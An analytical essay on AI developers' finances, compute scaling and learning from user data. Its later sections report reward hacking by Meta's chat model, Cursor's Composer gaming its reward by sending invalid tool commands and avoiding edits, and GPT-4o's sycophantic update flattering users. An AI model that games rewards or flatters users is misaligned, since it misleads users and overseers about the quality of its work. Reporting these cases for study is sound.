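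Whether Anthropic can pay depends more on when the payments are due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The later payments will be harder to meet. The company projects $451.6 billion of these costs by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Customers have committed to far less. Kahn puts the revenue Anthropic had under contract but had not yet earned at about $10.8 billion in June 2026.

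Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little and could be unable to pay if it arranged too much. He said the company plans for low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible. Its later commitments therefore suggest that even this cautious forecast rose sharply in 2026, though outsiders cannot check it.

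### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic then sold shares to the public. It had proposed $70 to $78 a share but settled on $83 on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A separate placement of $26 billion brought the total above $100 billion. Anthropic may have received somewhat less, because its *Form S-1* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the offering and keep the proceeds.

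The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By 2 December the company's value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, which was below its value at the offer price and about a fifth below its value at the first day's close. The public buyers bore that loss. Anthropic kept the money it had raised, but it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum again.

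### Suppliers that fund their customers

Critics call many of these arrangements circular. Amazon agreed to put up to $25 billion into Anthropic, according to inter.capital, and Anthropic agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. That minimum is about 19 percent of the orders Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. Investors see a supplier with a full order book and a developer with plenty of capital, and may pay more for both. If part of the demand is the supplier's own money coming back, investors are paying too much, and the extra capital they provide is based on sales that never took place.

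Outsiders have trouble tracing the money. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and identified 18 ties with suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four appeared by name in both the prospectus and the partners' filings. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

The investment, however, covers only part of the purchases. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's chips, at least $85 billion of the $110 billion must come from elsewhere. A supplier's investment also does not count as revenue for Anthropic. Its third-quarter sales came from customers, mostly businesses paying for what they use. Some of those customers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the published accounts do not show how much they buy for their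 own use. Their purchases would have to be very large to explain a tenfold rise in revenue in one year.

So circular finance seems to have amplified real demand for Anthropic more than it created artificial demand. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, whose sales cover less of its costs. AIStockWire's ledger lists about $300 billion of orders for Oracle's computing capacity, all from OpenAI. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed. Oracle's revenue from those orders depends heavily on whether investors keep funding OpenAI.

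Another risk exists even if no one exaggerates demand. Google owns shares in Anthropic, is one of its largest suppliers and guarantees rent on its data centers. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could lose in all three roles at once and would have less reason to provide new money just as others were also withdrawing.

### Late 2026

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had lowered its funding target from about $30 billion to $20 billion by the end of October, after some investors cut their commitments. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November, and the round was still open on 2 December.

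Meanwhile, OpenAI's need for money grew. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its 2026 cash burn, its spending minus the cash it takes in, to be about 80 percent higher than it had forecast. At $45 billion a year, $11 billion would last about three months. OpenAI projects that it will burn another $40 billion in 2027, assuming revenue triples to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and spending stayed on plan, the burn would be about $75 billion, less whatever OpenAI saved by serving fewer requests.

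The company's longer-term plans had also become more expensive. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares OpenAI's public compute target for 2030, given in February, with a private presentation from July. The later figure includes infrastructure, so the two may not cover the same things. In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. Planned spending could rise while projected burn fell because partners were to finance much of the construction, so the plan depends on their willingness to do so.

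AI-linked stocks also dropped sharply on Friday 30 October, at the end of a week in which investors questioned whether spending on data centers and chips would earn an adequate return, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Dina reported that the investors who cut their commitments to OpenAI did so during this sell-off.

A fall in share prices need not reduce spending. In the earlier example, if investors began to demand a return of 15 percent instead of 10, the value of certain success would drop from $683 billion to $381 billion, even though they expected the same profits. The developer's budget would change only if it needed to raise money at the new price. Anthropic's shares fell after its offering, when it already had the cash, so the decline need not have reduced its spending. Its reported commitments rose by $5.5 billion between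 2 and 10 November, soon after the October drop in AI shares.

The lower valuation by itself mattered little to OpenAI. Raising $20 billion at $1.25 trillion means giving up 1.6 percent of the company, compared with 1.4 percent at $1.4 trillion. The shortage of willing buyers is more serious. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and that it has postponed its share listing. Even so, its spending accelerated in the second half of 2026. The smaller round has reduced the money available for 2027, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI has bought fewer chips because of it.

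Anthropic's success may have made OpenAI's position harder. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June, analysts argued that investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A simpler explanation is OpenAI's higher price. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would cost about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 21 times for Anthropic in early December. Anthropic was also much closer to making a profit.

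The evidence of an actual slowdown in spending comes from the companies that build data centers. HedgeCo.Net notes that several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected. Spending below analysts' estimates can still be higher than the year before, and some of Microsoft's shortfall came from late deliveries of rented chips, not a lack of money. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Lower rents let a developer do more research for the same money. They also reduce what a lender could recover by selling or re-leasing the chips after a default, so a loan like the one behind Anthropic's TPUs would probably need a higher interest rate or a larger guarantee.

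## How fast the money loop can compound

A developer whose sales cover its research can carry on when investors turn cautious. How soon it gets there depends mainly on two growth rates. Suppose revenue grows by a factor *g* each year, the cost of research grows by a factor *c*, and margins hold. If sales pay for a share *s*₀ of research today, the share they pay for after *t* years is

*s* = *s*₀ × (*g*/*c*)ᵗ

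In early 2026, OpenAI's gross profit could have covered at most 26 percent of its research costs. If revenue then tripled every year while research costs doubled, gross profit would cover all research after about 3.3 years. If both tripled, the share would stay at 26 percent however large the company became.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing by a factor of about 3 a year at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic. That spending includes serving as well as research, so it is a rough guide to *c*. Epoch AI also fitted trends in which revenue grows by a factor of 3.4 a year at OpenAI and 10 at Anthropic, with weak evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed to a factor of 7 after July 2025. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for revenue to grow by a factor of about 2.2 in 2026. The table starts every case from a share of 26 percent so that only the growth rates differ, although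 Anthropic's real share is much higher.

| Growth rates | *g* | *c* | Yearly change in share | Years until sales cover research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3 | 2 | ×1.5 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI, fitted trend | 3.4 | 3 | ×1.13 | 10.8 |
| OpenAI, its reported budget | 2.2 | 3 | ×0.73 | Never |
| Anthropic, fitted trend | 10 | 4 | ×2.5 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, trend since July 2025 | 7 | 4 | ×1.75 | 2.4 |

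The companies' accounts fit these rates fairly well. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.50 in the first half of 2025 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter, so revenue covered about 43 percent of costs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) uses an adjusted loss, which would raise the share to 48 percent. On either figure, OpenAI's revenue is catching up with its costs slowly.

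OpenAI's revenue and costs grow at such similar rates that a small change in either rate moves the date a long way. If revenue quadrupled each year, the wait would fall from 10.8 years to 4.7. But Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. Two flat months would cut the share of costs covered by revenue by about a sixth if costs kept tripling each year.

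Insiders mostly blame the cool reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) dates the model's release to 17 November, so its reception can't explain the weeks before. Still, the loop depends on better models bringing in more money, and OpenAI's sales did not rise with GPT-6.2 Astra, at least for a few weeks, even though it had one of the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

The formula takes revenue growth as given, but the flywheel claim is that research causes that growth. Without outside money, a developer can fund the next generation of models only from the profit on the current one. GPT-5 earned back at most about 60 percent of its research cost, so without investors OpenAI would have had to shrink its research budget.

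Revenue also can't keep growing at its present pace for long. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. If that tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye think the jump in 2026 may have been a burst that came with good coding agents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought a similar burst in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, before growth fell to threefold in 2024. How long rapid growth lasts depends largely on whether each new level of capability opens a new market or customers are just finishing adopting the current one.

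### From money to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more work per watt. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because it used a small part of it. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of the year.

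The two companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy. AI progress would continue without that growth, since chips would still improve and companies could still run experiments on the ones they had.

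Computing power was already in short supply in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand, partly because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years. By May the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30 percent. While the number of chips is fixed, extra revenue mostly affects which companies get them. When Anthropic leased the Colossus 1 data center, it gained the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rival developer xAI lost the use of them. Anthropic could do more research, but the world's total compute did not change. The money loop therefore explains why one company overtakes another better than it explains why the whole field speeds up.

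Over a longer period, spending does produce more chips and buildings, but larger builds take longer. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware running for customers, and later that year it needed only weeks. That speed depends on having a finished building with power. Otherwise the data center has to be built first, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. If demand exceeds what existing chip factories can produce, the industry needs new ones, and each takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.

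Long construction times make the forecasts that Amodei described riskier. A company whose sales triple every year must size a two-year project for nine times its present revenue, and a three-year project for 27 times. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, someone has to spend about $385 billion on the ten that OpenAI did not have at the end of 2025.

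The supply of skilled staff is even harder to increase. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay to join the company. Offers like these move people between companies, but the number of people who can do the work grows much more slowly than hiring budgets.

Spending also has diminishing returns. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, while the leading developers' compute spending has tripled or quadrupled each year. Spending has therefore grown by 8 to 10 percent for every point gained. Other things changed over the same period, especially methods, so this figure isn't a measure of how much more spending a point requires. But it suggests that budgets have to keep multiplying just to hold the pace steady. If so, a loop that compounds money at a constant rate would produce progress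 at a constant pace, and slower revenue growth would mean slower progress.

### Models in which investors respond to returns

Some forecasters have built the loop into models of the whole economy, where investment rises when people expect AI to pay off. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), one of the fullest of these models, investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and software. Together these determine effective compute, which is raw computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency. Training on more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

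The equation for software is the most useful one for judging what money buys:

*yearly growth of software efficiency* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

*S* is the efficiency reached so far, *I* is spending on software research, *θ* is a constant and *λ* sets how strongly growth responds to spending. If *φ* is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress slows as *S* rises if the budget stays constant. In this model, steady progress requires a growing budget. If the budget multiplies by *c* each year, efficiency eventually grows by a factor of *c*^(*λ*/*φ*) a year, until it nears its ceiling. When *λ* equals *φ*, a budget that triples every year eventually triples efficiency every year.

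*GATE* also makes haste expensive. If a developer adds chips each year equal to *x* times its existing stock, their cost rises above the normal price by a factor of

((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χax*)

where *a* and *χ* describe how badly supply chains cope with sudden orders. With *a* at 1 and *χ* at 2, a buyer pays 1.5 times the normal price to add chips equal to its whole stock each year, and 2.5 times to add three times its stock. The paper considers values of *χ* above 2, which make the penalty steeper. Chips also lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so part of every budget only replaces what has aged.

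*GATE* bases its step from compute to automation on Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from noticeably affecting the economy to being able to do all the work in it. Davidson measures the distance between these two points in tenfold increases of effective compute. *GATE* assumes that each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose takeoff requires four tenfold increases. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and takeoff lasts 2.9 years. If investment stalls and only software improves, takeoff lasts 5.1 years, or longer if software research slows without new chips. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true distance.

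The models differ in how they set investment. In Davidson's model, spending speeds up once AI has automated enough work for its value to be obvious. *GATE* has a single planner who looks ahead and chooses investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, so it invests before AI earns much. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from results, which would normally lead to more moderate investment. *GATE* produces scenarios rather than a single forecast. In some of them, growth accelerates because output funds more AI, which raises output further.

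*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the supply and quality of data, reduces algorithmic progress to one number and treats the list of human tasks as fixed. The planner is a bigger problem for comparing companies with a state program, because it has no customers or competitors and can direct money from anywhere in the economy. That makes it more like a government than like Anthropic. *GATE* can therefore show what happens if investment grows, but not whether selling a product makes investment grow faster.

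*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from past trends instead. A time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at constant rates. The paper adds the assumption that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and derives that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projection, in which growth slows, agents that succeed at month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive 7 years later than on the old trend.

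If that is right, the money loop matters a great deal. But two smooth trends over the same six years could have many causes, and the model assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more chips. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since then.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that to train a model, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may well have used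 more.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with the computing power these companies own or rent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million of them could finish the run in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a more realistic 40 percent. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. Spreading the run over a year would take about 8,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $240 million at $30,000 each. Anthropic spent about 40 times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

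So revenue has not mainly paid for ever larger final training runs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 凤凰网 explains that developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own figures show how much work after pretraining can improve a model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

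How much faster research goes with more money depends on how well chips and people substitute for each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress* ∝ *labor*^0.55 × *research compute*^0.45

Tripling a company's research compute while keeping the same staff speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. Tripling the staff with the same compute speeds it up by a factor of 1.8, and tripling both speeds it up by a factor of 3. On these numbers, salaries are at least as good a use of revenue as chips, provided there are people to hire. AI systems that do research also count as labor, which is one reason developers use their own models for research.

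Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute a finding by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The correction depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

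Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be the result of compute growth. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes experiments on the pretraining innovations of the past decade. Two innovations account for 91 percent of the efficiency gains when the results are extrapolated to runs of 2 × 10²³ operations. One is the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger runs, so developers would have gained much less from either without bigger budgets.

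Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many innovations work this way but thinks the effect on current estimates is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months and the size of training runs changes little in that time. Kaplan's figures give this view some support, since Claude kept improving in 2026 while most runs used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

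Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Older work on pretraining found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, measuring the fall in compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. Fast catch-up limits the advantage a developer can buy with revenue. At sixfold a year, a developer whose training budget is a sixth of the leader's could reach the leader's present level about a year later, if it had access to the same methods. At 16-fold, it would need less than eight months.

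## What developers learn from users

A rival with the leader's methods and budget may still lack the leader's interaction data, the record of how people use its product. This data affects the speed of progress if it makes models much better and if developers without users can't learn the same things another way.

### From a conversation to a training signal

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company used this process to improve the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

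The product first logs each conversation and what the user does next. Automatic checks then remove unsafe messages and details that could identify someone. Users send far more messages than Meta can train on, so the company drops near-duplicates and balances the rest. For example, at least 10 percent of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no single character may account for more than 3 percent.

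Developers can use the remaining conversations to train a model in several ways. Meta pays annotators to compare two possible replies and pick the more engaging one, which produces a preference pair. User behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, can also serve as a label. Developers can even use messages that drew no reaction, by having the next model answer them during training.

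Meta uses the preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score *r*. The scores should predict which of two replies people will prefer:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose the reward model scores reply *a* at 0.5 and reply *b* at 1.5. The difference is −1, so it predicts a 0.27 probability that an annotator will choose *a*. If the annotator chooses *a*, training raises *a*'s score and lowers *b*'s. Once the scores reach 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the predicted probability is 0.73. Further training on this pair changes the scores less, because each update is proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability.

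The reward model can then score replies that no person has read. The chat model writes several replies to a user's message, and Meta trains it on the highest-scoring one if the score passes a threshold. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Before a full release, Meta runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the current one. Each group usually receives a tenth of the traffic for a week.

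Seven of the eight models released after the launch raised engagement in these tests. The largest gain was a 19.4 percent increase in use among people who used the characters at all. The exception was version 12, which people used 2.9 percent less, even though the reward model trained on user traffic rated its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time. The chat model had learned to score well in ways that people did not enjoy, a failure known as reward hacking, and its replies were also full of emojis. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

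Recent user messages were better training data than older ones. When Meta trained one model on messages sent to the latest version and another on messages sent to earlier versions, the first got 10.6 percent more use. A company with constant traffic always has recent messages to train on, but a dataset bought once becomes outdated.

### Cursor's accept and reject decisions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models directly on what users do. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Because the model learns from these responses, Cursor did not have to pay anyone to judge the suggestions. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in September 2025.

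Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10 percent chance. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each update and collect the data for the next one.

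The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This made the product better, but it is weak evidence that the model had improved at programming.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

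Composer also found loopholes. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

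Users may give feedback less often as agents improve. Most of Composer's users responded within an hour of an edit, but someone who gives an agent a long job may check back only every few hours. Composer's developer expects each of these responses to be more informative, because the user is judging a finished result.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

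OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

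Giving more weight to user approval can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts a fifth as much as quality, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 1.00 to 0.88. If approval counts three-fifths as much, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.24 to 1.20.

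The GPT‑4o update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

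OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes. An experiment at Meta comes closer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. With the largest weight, Love reactions rose by 28 percent and the model's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. With a third of that weight, reactions rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

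The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too early, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. The reward model behind these changes was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts rose by 28 percent, but only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the gain was 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

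### Which conversations developers can use

Much of what a developer's customers type is never used for training. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit permission (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). This policy had set the company apart from its competitors, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train models on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide, and the setting allows training unless they switch it off. The change covers new and resumed chats, and Claude Code sessions on those plans. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses.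 It uses automatic tools to filter or obscure sensitive details, and it doesn't train future models on chats that users have deleted.

The new terms did not cover business customers, governments, schools or anyone who connects Claude to their own software, whether directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* states that the company "may not train models on Customer Content", meaning both what customers send and what the model returns. The company may use feedback that customers choose to give. Businesses can also opt in to training through the Development Partner Program, which is covered in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

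These exclusions separate the data loop from the sales loop. Anthropic earns most of its money from usage-based sales, mainly to businesses, and those customers supply little of the training data unless they opt in. Consumers supply more of it, and many of them pay nothing.

Anthropic was already among the leading developers when it trained on very few consumer chats, which is partial evidence that a developer can compete without many of them. Its progress since it began training on more of them does not show what the extra data contributed, because the company was also improving its methods and adding compute.

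European rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, confirms that the company used chats and coding sessions from people who allowed it or sent feedback. It also lists web pages, licensed and private datasets, AI-generated data and records of staff using unreleased models, but gives no amounts for any source. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, in its review *Claude Opus 5*, criticizes the summary for not naming the services from which Anthropic collected user data.

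### Diminishing returns

In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study when learning from customers gives a company a lasting lead. They distinguish two kinds of learning. Across-user learning uses one customer's data to improve the product for everyone. Within-user learning improves the product only for that customer, as when a chatbot remembers someone's job. This may stop the customer from switching to a rival, but it doesn't improve the next model.

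Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) explains that only across-user learning makes a product better for each customer as the number of customers grows. Hagiu disputes the belief, held by many executives, that more customers bring more data, which brings more customers, until competitors fade away. He calls this thinking "usually wrong" in an article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*.

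The advantage a leader gets from having more user data depends on how quickly the value of extra data falls. If each tenfold increase in data cuts a product's errors by 20 percent, a leader with ten times its rival's data would make 20 percent fewer errors, and would need ten times more data again for the next 20 percent cut. If the gains stop by the time a company has as much data as the rival, the leader's extra data gives it no advantage.

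Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) found diminishing returns of this kind in Amazon's forecasts of how many units of each product it would sell. The forecasts improved as Amazon collected a longer sales history for a product, but each addition helped less. Data on more products in the same category made almost no difference. That second result probably doesn't apply well to language models, which can use what they learn about one subject to answer questions about another.

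The evidence from search engines is mixed. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied changes in how long search engines stored users' searches, and found little sign that shorter storage made the results less accurate. In the US government's case against Google, however, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that the volume of searches Google received helped it improve its results, and that its deals to be the default search engine kept that volume from rivals. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors.

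Both findings can be true. A search engine soon collects enough clicks to rank the results for a common search, but it may receive a rare one only a few times a year, so a larger rival has an advantage on rare searches. Better methods can shrink that advantage. The 2025 ruling describes a newer Google ranking model that gave better results than earlier ones after training on a hundredth as much data.

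Language models depend less than search engines on having seen a particular question before. Clicks are almost direct evidence of which page answers a search, but a search engine needs new clicks for each unusual search. A language model can often answer a new question from what it learned in pretraining. User data still helps where pretraining was insufficient. Meta's AI characters, for instance, often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. The company collected examples of the failure from live traffic and reduced the failure rate from 75 to 1.5 percent on a set of difficult cases.

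Nie and colleagues also directly measured the value of newer data for language models. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the September batch 72.5 percent of the time. Adding three later batches raised that only to 74.2 percent. On the December batch, the September model was right only 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while the model trained on all four batches was right 74.2 percent of the time. A developer in this position therefore needs a steady supply of recent data more than the largest archive.

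The number of users also determines how small an improvement an A/B test can detect. If each message is independent, a developer would need about 77 million messages in each group to distinguish a 1 percent relative change in Love reactions from chance, because the reactions are so rare. If users accepted a quarter of all suggestions, detecting the same relative change in that rate would take about 230,000 suggestions per group, which is fewer than the number of requests Tab handles in a minute. A large user base therefore helps much more with measuring rare reactions than common ones.

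### Substitutes for user data

Developers can pay annotators for the kind of feedback that users give for free. Meta relied mainly on paid annotators for the reward signals used to train its AI characters, even though it had data from millions of users, because user behaviour remained noisy after heavy filtering. Of the user signals it tried, only thumbs-up and continuing the conversation were reliable enough to help select training data. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that organises paid annotation. Meta would have had less reason to make the deal if its own users' reactions could have replaced paid annotation.

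Paid experts can also judge things that users can't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal contract often doesn't know whether the answer is right, so a thumbs-up mostly shows that the answer was pleasant or sounded convincing. A lawyer can check it, but experts are expensive and can't easily predict what people will ask next month. Meta combined the two sources after the launch, when most of the conversations its annotators judged came from real users.

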